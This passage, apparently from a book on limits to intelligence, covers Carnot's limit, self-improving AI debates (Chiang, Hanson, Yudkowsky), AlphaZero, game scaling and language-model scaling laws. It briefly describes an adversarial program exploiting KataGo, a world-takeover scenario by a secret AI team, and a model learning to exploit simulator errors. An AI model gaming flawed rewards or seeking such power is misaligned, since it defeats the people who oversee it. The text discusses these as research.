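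Many engineers elsewhere refused to believe the results. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued in the journal of the Institution of Civil Engineers that the Cornish figures exceeded the natural limits of steam. He relied on the caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a fluid that could not be created or destroyed, and the engines did exceed his limits. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended the practice of Lancashire's engineers, called the figures "gross exaggerations".

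### Carnot's limit

Steam engines have a limit, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the principle behind it in 1824. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Carnot argued that the best possible performance depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold sides. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, which would put all the heat back, and there would still be work left over. The pair could then run for ever without fuel, which Carnot took to be impossible.

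Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, freed the argument from the caloric theory. In its modern form, the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Water boils at 373 K under normal pressure, and 293 K is a comfortable room. Between these temperatures the maximum is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent, so at least 79 of every 100 units of heat must go to waste. With steam at 873 K, the maximum is about 66 percent.

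Newcomen's engine was subject to this limit for more than a century before anyone knew the limit existed. Nobody could have discovered it by watching engines improve. Cornish boilers produced steam at roughly 414 K, which limits efficiency to about 29 percent, but the best Cornish engines turned only about 9 percent of their coal's energy into work, partly because heat escaped up the chimney. Progress slowed when the engines had reached only about a third of the maximum efficiency, so the slowdown did not mean they were near the limit. Similarly, small recent gains in brains or machines would not by themselves show that intelligence is near its limit.

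The ceiling also rises with the temperature of the steam. The best coal-fired power stations now use steam at around 873 K and turn nearly half of the fuel's energy into electricity, with turbines and alloys that no one had in 1840. Carnot's formula doesn't apply to machines that don't run on heat. A fuel cell, for example, makes electricity from hydrogen without burning it, and its theoretical maximum efficiency at room temperature is about 83 percent. Someone who proposes a ceiling for intelligence therefore has to say which kinds of mind it covers and how high it is.

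Even after an engine reaches its maximum efficiency, its builders can keep increasing its power by making it larger and burning more fuel. A large modern turbine delivers about a thousand megawatts, as much as 240,000 engines like Newcomen's at Dudley Castle, and most of that increase comes from size and speed. The difference between efficiency and power matters for proposals such as François Chollet's, which treat intelligence as a ratio with a maximum. A mind that made perfect use of each piece of experience could still have more experience and more time to think about it. How much the extra thinking would be worth depends on the task, and comparisons with machines tend to obscure this.

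### Cranes and dragsters

Shane Legg uses machines to argue that human intelligence is not the upper limit. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he points out that people can't outrun a dragster, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and he expects machines to surpass people in cognition too. He bases this on the physical differences between brains and data centres. A brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs a few pounds, while a data centre can use 200 megawatts and weigh several million pounds. The data centre's signals also travel much faster and at a much higher frequency. By Legg's count, the data centre is ahead by a factor of between a million and a hundred million in all four respects: power, weight, signal speed and signal frequency.

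The crane is the clearest of his examples. Its design is an arrangement of beams, cables and pulleys. It can lift more than an arm because it uses steel and motors, and its limit is the load at which the steel breaks or the crane tips over. The strongest people can lift about half a tonne off the ground, while a crane at a shipyard in Yantai, China, has lifted more than 20,000 tonnes. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that evolution must have brought us to the limits of physics.

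But lifting is unusual in that its resources add up. Two cranes can lift twice as much as one, whereas two people who don't understand a proof may understand it no better together. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. A data centre needn't be divided into separate minds like this team, but we can't judge from its size alone how well it turns computing power into thought. The crane, the dragster and the telescope are three different designs, each useless for the others' work. They show that machines can surpass humans at lifting, racing and seeing, but they fit LeCun's picture of specialists at least as well as they fit a single general design.

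Legg's own view is more qualified than the comparison. He told Google DeepMind's interviewer that larger models and more data would not be enough to make AI reliable, and that a system that keeps learning may need new parts, such as a memory for particular events. He also conceded that some problems may be so hard to compute that a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people.

Jennings, who believes that thought has only eight modes, replied to Legg's dragster example that a dragster is faster than a bicycle, but both travel on wheels, so the dragster is the same kind of thing with a bigger engine. The design here is a vehicle with driven wheels, and grip and air resistance limit its speed. A sprinting cyclist produces perhaps 1.5 kilowatts and reaches 75 kilometres an hour on the flat. A top dragster produces about 8,000 kilowatts and exceeds 530 kilometres an hour. It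 has some 5,000 times the power but only about seven times the speed, partly because the power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of the speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. By contrast, doubling a crane's load at the same lifting speed takes only twice the power.

Jennings is right that the wheels work in the same way, but this does not limit how large the gain can be, and a vehicle seven times as fast wins every race. The history of transport also counts against him, because people have built vehicles that work differently. Ships cross oceans and rockets reach the Moon, which no car could do however large its engine. His comparison supports the completeness of human thought only if we already assume that every possible mind works in the same basic way as a human one.

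### The compiler that stops improving

Unlike a crane, an artificial intelligence might build better versions of itself. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The New Yorker in March 2021 that this would not lead to an explosion of intelligence. A reader's summary of his essay, also titled *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, outlines his main example, which is about compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can carry out. The example starts with a poor compiler, C1, which produces slow programs.

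1. You write the text of a better compiler, one that produces fast programs, and use C1 to translate it. The result, C2, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because C1 translated it.
2. You use C2 to translate the same text again. The result, C3, produces fast programs and also runs fast.
3. You use C3 to translate the text once more, and get another copy of C3.

The improvement stops because C2 and C3 have the same source code, so they translate every program the same way, although C3 runs faster. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, rely on this when they have it translate itself repeatedly and treat any difference between the last two versions as a sign of a fault.

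In this example, the design is the compiler's source code, the gain is speed, and the limit is set by the optimization methods its author wrote into it. A compiler must preserve exactly what a program does, even when it compiles itself. It stops improving because nothing in the process is allowed to change the source code. An AI that improved itself would do the programmer's job and write better source code, as people did to get from C1 to C2.

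For every compiler, someone could write a better one. A perfect compiler would turn every program into the shortest program that does the same thing. It would therefore reduce every program that runs for ever without producing anything to the same short endless loop, revealing which programs never stop. Turing proved that no general method can do this. Computer scientists jokingly call the result the full-employment theorem for compiler writers. It doesn't guarantee that the next compiler will be much better. In 1998 Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research estimated that better compilers doubled the speed of programs only about every 18 years, while better hardware did so every 18 months.

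One commenter in *Story of Your Strife* (2021), a MetaFilter discussion of Chiang's essay, explained why such gains might be small. A modern compiler is a large collection of separate tools, each of which looks for one kind of improvement, and producing faster programs takes longer. The commenter had found the same trade-offs in designing antennas and saw no reason why engineering a general intelligence would be different. If intelligence is also a collection of separate tools, as the ensemble hypothesis holds, self-improvement would be possible but slow.

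Chiang also doubted that a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to produce someone with an IQ of 350. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply on a personal blog, proposes an easier step, from 300 to 301, repeated fifty times. This works only if the steps don't shrink. If the first step gains one point and each later step gains half as much as the one before, the IQ never reaches 302. The blogger's better argument is that modern AI improves when it gets more computing power, even if nobody understands the resulting network, whereas a compiler on a faster computer mostly produces the same program sooner. The blogger accepts that a mind's generality may have a limit, but sees no reason for it to lie at the human level. The limit could be far higher, though the blogger offers no way to estimate it.

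### Many small gains or a few general insights

Chiang thinks that civilisations improve themselves even if individual minds do not. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, largely accepts this point but disagrees with his conclusion about computers. Cornwall's engineers are a good example, because none of them could have tripled the engine's duty alone. Nuvolari's doctoral thesis, *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004), likewise treats technical progress as the result of learning by many people and firms.

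In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", the economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden leap in machine intelligence by imagining someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness. The discoverer uses it to improve his health, wealth and work, then the theory itself, and can soon take over the world. The story seems silly because "better" is a summary of many unrelated qualities, and we don't expect one discovery to improve them all. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar summary of whatever makes minds perform well.

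He gave more detailed reasons in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argues against a scenario in which one small team finds a powerful new design for AI, keeps it secret, and overtakes the rest of the world within days or months. He objects that in sixty years of AI research, the overall design of a system had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. He thinks brains resemble cities and ecosystems, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall design. He also thinks many separate modules contribute to each mental task, which would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Finally, he argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

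The passage lists fifteen such reasons, and a reader complained that the works it cites offer much weaker support than its tone suggests. Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson was also writing a year before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the sixty years he covers don't include the change of design that would best test his first objection. His argument is strongest against the secret team scenario. Small gains spread over many makers could still make machines far more intelligent than humans, though the whole industry would probably reach that point at about the same time.

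Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in blog posts in 2008, which MIRI later published as a book. Yudkowsky replied that some gains are general insights, pieces of abstract knowledge that make many problems easier at once. In *recursion magic*, he applied this to EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for finding new ones. With Lenat's help it won a national war-game tournament two years running, but it soon stopped improving itself. Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked insight and so had to search blindly where a person would see a shortcut. On this view, EURISKO stopped for much the same reason as Chiang's compiler, and a program with insight need not stop there.

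*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises a post in which Yudkowsky argued that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or take off. He thought steady progress at a human pace very unlikely. If each gain leads to a further gain nine-tenths as large, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain, but if each leads to a slightly larger one, growth has no limit. Progress would be steady only if the ratio stayed very close to one, and he saw no reason for it to do so.

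But the ratio can fall as engineers use up the easy improvements and rise again when someone finds a new approach. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and deliberately used each new tool to build the next. Engelbart's team did not outpace the rest of the world. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson also questioned whether computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive, even at creating better computer tools. The larger the gain, the stronger his case, because computers helped people build better computers for decades without the take-off that Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Yudkowsky can answer that people still did the thinking, and their brains did not improve.

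The history of the steam engine partly supports each man's argument. To the Cornish engineers, duty must have looked much like betterness, a single number that depended on boilers, valves, pumps and a hundred other details. Yet there was also a general theory behind it, based on Carnot's principle, which applies to every engine that runs on heat. The theory contributed little to the Cornish engineers' gains, most of which they made before they understood it. In the 1890s, however, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory to design a new kind of engine. In 1897 his engine turned about 26 percent of its fuel's energy into work, roughly twice as much as good steam engines of the time. Getting there took four years of failed prototypes, and he had to abandon the cycle he had first derived from the theory because it would have delivered too little power.

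## Chess and Go programs that went past human play

Programmers can test a change to a game-playing program in minutes by having it play games and checking whether its results improve. This makes board games the clearest case of one method that started below human beginners and went far beyond the best human players.

### One way of learning, three games

For decades the strongest chess programs relied on knowledge that people had written into them. Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, judged a position by adding up features such as the value of the pieces, the structure of the pawns and the safety of the king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a DeepMind program called AlphaZero that had none of this knowledge. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself,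 repeating these steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability. It also forecasts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions and moves it has seldom tried. The better a move turns out, the more of the 800 visits it receives.
3. The program picks a move at random, with more visits making a move more likely, and then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
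4. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's shares of visits, and its forecasts towards the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60 percent and a retreat 10 percent. The search finds that the capture allows checkmate four moves later, so it makes 700 of its 800 visits to the retreat. Training then raises the network's probability for the retreat towards 88 percent. In similar positions the network will favour the retreat from the start, so the search can use its visits to examine the moves that follow.

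Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters, where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the network's forecast, π is the share of visits a move received and *p* is the probability the network gave that move. Each round of AlphaZero's training adds new information, because the search looks further ahead than the network and every game ends in a definite result. Chiang's compiler, by contrast, stopped improving because recompiling the same source code added nothing.

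Silver and colleagues applied this method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. They supplied the rules of each game, which the search needs to work out where moves lead and who has won. They also wrote a format for the moves and one for the board, which uses grids to mark, for example, where White's knights stand. They adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and ended very long games of chess and shogi as draws. Nearly everything else stayed the same, including search settings that DeepMind had tuned for Go.

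| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids describing the position | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves in the network's output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Games of self-play | 21 million | 44 million | 24 million |
| Training time | 34 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | Stockfish | Elmo, the 2017 champion |
| Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | 60, 0, 40 | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 |

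The training times were short only because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. Critics objected that the match gave Stockfish little memory and exactly one minute for every move. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match under conditions closer to a real tournament, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program could be both general and strong.

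AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It won because its network was better at picking out the moves worth examining. This is evidence that speed is not the only way a machine can beat people at thinking, although AlphaZero still examined far more positions a second than any person can.

Silver and colleagues used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go at all. A better learning method would probably improve play in all three games, as the compact hypothesis predicts. Still, AlphaZero resembles a general ability to build specialised processes more than a single process that handles everything.

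The most general design did not stay ahead. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced most of its handwritten rules for evaluating positions with a small neural network and kept the fast search they had built for chess. Stockfish has won most of the main engine championships since. Its developers have trained the network partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns as AlphaZero did, so some of the specialised program's strength comes from the general method.

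### What a rating lead means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent. A lead of 700 points gives about 98 percent, so the stronger player should score 98 points in 100 games, for instance by winning 96 and drawing 4.

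AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best engine of July 2020 a rating of 3558, from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest human rating it records is 2882, which Carlsen reached in May 2014. The 676-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 98 percent for the engine.

Engines are undoubtedly stronger than people, but the exact figure of 676 is uncertain because the two ratings come from different pools. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and people earn theirs against people. Adding 200 points to every rating in one pool would not change any predicted result within it, so only games between people and engines can connect the pools. Top players now rarely play such games. The last reigning world champion to play a serious match against a computer was Vladimir Kramnik, who lost to Deep Fritz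 in 2006.

Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, but Go programs have provided an exception. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played ordinary Go badly. It let KataGo's stones form a large ring and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo's network failed to detect the danger in time. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. A program can be far better than people at ordinary play and still have a weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

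### How strength grows with computation

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much additional computation improves play. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, so he could make the game harder without changing its rules. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play about 700 million games.

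At first, more training brought no improvement over random play. Then strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, until the programs reached perfect play. During that rise, a program with twice the computation of its opponent won about two games in three. Jones points out that if you draw two random numbers and your opponent draws one, you also have a two-thirds chance of having the highest. Hex programs may similarly have a stock of strategies that grows with computation, and the program with the better strategy wins, although Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

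He had also wondered whether strength would jump at some point, as if a network had gained a key insight, but it rose smoothly. This counts only weakly against Ruthenis's expectation of a leap, because Hex has very simple rules and every network used the same learning method. The computation needed also rises steeply, since a lead of 500 points takes ten times the opponent's computation and a lead of 1,000 takes a hundred times.

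Other games show a similar trend. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers follows a power law in network size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of Elo points. In some of these games, the pattern holds only over part of the range of sizes.

A program can also use more computation during play. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had versions of Belle, the champion chess machine he co-designed, play each other at different search depths. Searching one move further ahead, counting each side's move separately, added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. Jones found that computation before the game can replace computation during it. A Hex program given ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

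In chess, draws hide part of the improvement. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, a score of 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points even though it never lost. In shogi it lost eight games to Elmo, but its score of 91 percent corresponds to a lead of about 400. If two players drew 98 games in 100 and the stronger one won the other two, the lead would be 7 points. Organisers of engine tournaments now start games from unbalanced positions, because the best engines would otherwise draw almost every time.

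### Perfect play as a limit set by the game

A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the best result it can force. In principle, anyone could find the perfect moves by working backwards from finished games. You can force a win if at least one move leaves your opponent with only losing replies, and you will lose to best play if every move gives your opponent a forced win. Programmers have done this for every chess position with up to seven pieces. The whole game has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play*, so a computer that examined 10^18 a second would need about 3 × 10^21 years.

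Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect player could score only slightly more than half against an engine that rarely makes a mistake. Against the best human players, the engines of 2020 had an expected score of about 98 percent, so perfect play could add no more than about two percentage points. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, but machines have already made most of that improvement, at least as measured by results against people.

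John Nash proved in the late 1940s that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy, but his proof doesn't give any of its moves. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never does harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Because Hex can't end in a draw, one of the players must have a winning strategy, so it must be the first. Jones's programs learned to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 board in about three hours on one graphics card, but each extra row and column took seven times the computation. At that rate, a 19 × 19 board, the size used for Go, would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card.

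Checkers, or English draughts, is small enough to solve. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team in Canada proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, so even the most intelligent player could do no better against a perfect opponent. Their program Chinook can't lose. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) explains that this is a weak solution, because it doesn't cover every position that could arise after mistakes. It adds that a program could still get better at beating weak players, because two moves that both keep the draw may set very different traps.

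Marion Tinsley, Chinook's greatest human opponent, was already close to the limit of checkers. He lost only a handful of games in about forty years, and he drew all six games he played against Chinook in their 1994 match before illness forced him to withdraw. Carlsen is much further from the limit of chess, so how far a machine can surpass people depends on the game as well as the machine.

### How long programs took to pass human players

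Yudkowsky infers from the similarity of human brains that human intelligence covers only a narrow band. If so, programs should cross it quickly. AI Impacts measured how long programs took to cross the human range in several games. It drew on its pages on chess and checkers, Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and its own *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), which covers a fast-moving war game.

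| Game | Level reached | Time from beginner level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Checkers | about equal to the best human, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | above the best human, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | high professional | about 21 years |

The starting dates are rough. The estimate that a chess program played like a beginner in 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and early Go programs did not play in tournaments. The end date for chess is also debatable, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before any program overtook the best human rating. But even if these dates moved by several years, programs would still have taken decades to cross the human range in every game. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander drew the same conclusion from Grace's data. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*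 concludes that the range of human ability is substantial compared with the distance below it, but doesn't address how far ability could extend above us.

The time programs take to cross the human range is an imperfect measure of its width, because it also depends on how fast computers improve and how many people work on the problem. AlphaZero went from random moves to stronger play than Stockfish in four hours, passing through the whole human range on the way, though this required decades of earlier research and thousands of chips. A single training run can therefore be very fast even in a field that has progressed slowly. Grace is right about how long researchers took to learn how to build such a program, but that history gives little reassurance that a program with a good method and enough computing power will improve slowly.

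### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Deutsch holds that people could understand anything a superior mind discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) test a small part of this claim by looking for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had considered. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the chosen line. A pattern counted as a useful idea only if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find good moves in positions it hadn't trained on. The researchers also discarded patterns that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games could. Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates remained, partly because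 many of the others were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
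| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which drew an enemy pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's position, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later.

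The result is encouraging but tentative, because only four people took part and no comparison group attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the grandmasters may have just learned to expect strange moves. The test also counted only AlphaZero's own move as correct, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero. Even after studying, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the moves.

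*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. People and machines seem to discover some of the same ideas because those ideas help win games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that drive its play. This drop doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain ideas people could never grasp, since a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form would also be hard to detect.

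Chess also has moves that people can verify but not explain. In one seven-piece position, one side can force checkmate, but it takes 549 moves. A computer can show that each move is correct, yet for long stretches grandmasters can't say what the moves are for. In Deutsch's terms, they can predict the win without being able to explain it.

### Problems without exact rules

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists, citing as evidence the fact that Carlsen plays chess worse than engines do. Engines are specialists too, and board games suit them unusually well. Both players can see the whole position, and the rules determine exactly what each move does and who has won. AlphaZero could therefore play 44 million games of chess without risk or delay, always against an opponent of its own strength. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, calls games "a constrained kind of environment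 where we can make progress" in Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don't stand a chance against AI*.

Some of these conditions matter less than they seem to. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which searched using learned predictions of the consequences of its moves instead of rules supplied by programmers. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and also learned dozens of video games. But it still learned from enormous numbers of games, each with a definite score. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof used a method based on AlphaZero's to search for mathematical proofs and solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics is far more open-ended than chess, but a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

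Medicine offers no such check, because no simulator reproduces a patient accurately. A program that proposed treatments for Alzheimer's disease could not play out their effects millions of times. If it practised on an inaccurate simulator, it would learn to exploit the errors, much as Pelrine exploited the Go program's mistake. Real trials take years, and each patient reveals only the effect of the treatment received. In politics and business, people also disagree about which outcome counts as a win, so a program would have no agreed result to learn from.

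## Language models from GPT-2 to late 2026

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in a text. Medicine, politics and business rarely give a learner a definite result, but text about them does, because each prediction can be checked against the word that follows. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another, to raise the probability of the token that came next.

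OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion and nearly the same design, so the difference between them is almost entirely scale. The GPT-3 models were not specifically trained to do arithmetic, but when given a few examples, the full model added two-digit numbers almost without error, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of such sums right.

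### The bitter lesson

A year before GPT-3, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In his account, a program improves at once when researchers write what they know into it, but the gains level off and a rival that relies on more computation overtakes it. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep benefiting from more computation, and AlphaZero uses both.

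Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten illustrates the lesson with a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, whose program supposedly improved every time he fired a linguist. In Alexander's account, most experts thought that trusting in general "intelligence" was like trusting in horsepower without learning about pistons, and OpenAI succeeded by ignoring them and building a very large network. He adds that the network must be arranged in a mildly clever way. The arrangement has a considerable effect on how far scaling goes. A transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones, while older recurrent networks passed along a running summary. When OpenAI's researchers enlarged both kinds in 2020, the transformers did better, mainly because they made more use of long passages.

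Sutton himself doesn't think language models are a clear case of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

### Scaling laws and the irreducible loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then average over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and computation grow. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent if there was enough data, while the exact shape of the network made little difference.

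Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. *E*, the irreducible loss, is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Hoffmann's group estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

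The group's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the second term is about 0.083, the third is about 0.163, and the loss is about 1.94. A model with that loss typically gives the correct token a probability of 14 percent, compared with 18 percent for a model at the irreducible loss. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens. Its second term is smaller, at 0.05, but its third is 0.25, so the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did perform better, and developers concluded that they had been increasing the size of their models too fast and the amount of training data too slowly.

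In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's graphs and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them. Their refit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Chinchilla's predicted loss hardly changes, at 1.97, but its distance from the irreducible loss shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. Because the estimate of irreducible loss changed this much when the same data were re-examined, it is an uncertain guide to where improvement will stop.

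Even an exact value for the irreducible loss would limit only how well a model can predict text. This loss consists of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove, such as the name that follows "My neighbour's dog is called" at the start of a letter. A large gain in ability can also barely change the loss. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by solving a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1 percent to 99 percent. The average loss falls by less than 0.005, even though the model now solves problems it used to fail.

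Predicting text can require more skill than writing it, so training on human text does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it. A writer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by the two factors, but a model that reads the product first must factorise it to predict what comes next. People are also poor at predicting text. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked volunteers to guess the next token of ordinary web text. They were right about 30 percent of the time, while GPT-3 was right nearly half the time, though it was not generally considered more intelligent than the volunteers.

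According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists take these curves as a sign that models are converging on one universal process, while pluralists see models getting better at particular tests. The curves are consistent with both views, because a collection of unrelated skills can produce the same smooth curve as a single improving method, as Eric Michaud and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose the *k*th most useful skill matters in proportion to 1/*k*^(1+α), and a model learns the most useful skills first. Once it has learned *n* of them, the loss from the rest is proportional to 1/*n*^α. If α is 0.34, learning ten times as many skills reduces that loss to 46 percent of its previous value.

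### What developers added to the design

GPT-3 continued text in whatever way seemed likely, so it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In 2022 OpenAI asked people to rank its models' answers, then used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to make the models give more of the kind people preferred. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

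A second use of reinforcement learning changed what models could solve. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem.
2. The program rewards each attempt that ends in the right answer.
3. For each attempt, training subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
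4. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

The success rate of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without any change to the network's structure. The model's solutions became much longer, and it began to check its steps and start again when an approach failed.

Longer solutions help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more lets it do more computation on the problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computation it could use on a question.

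OpenAI's next releases offer a rough test of how much each approach contributes. In February 2025, OpenAI published results for GPT-4.5, made mainly by scaling up training on text, alongside results for the earlier GPT-4o and for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason.

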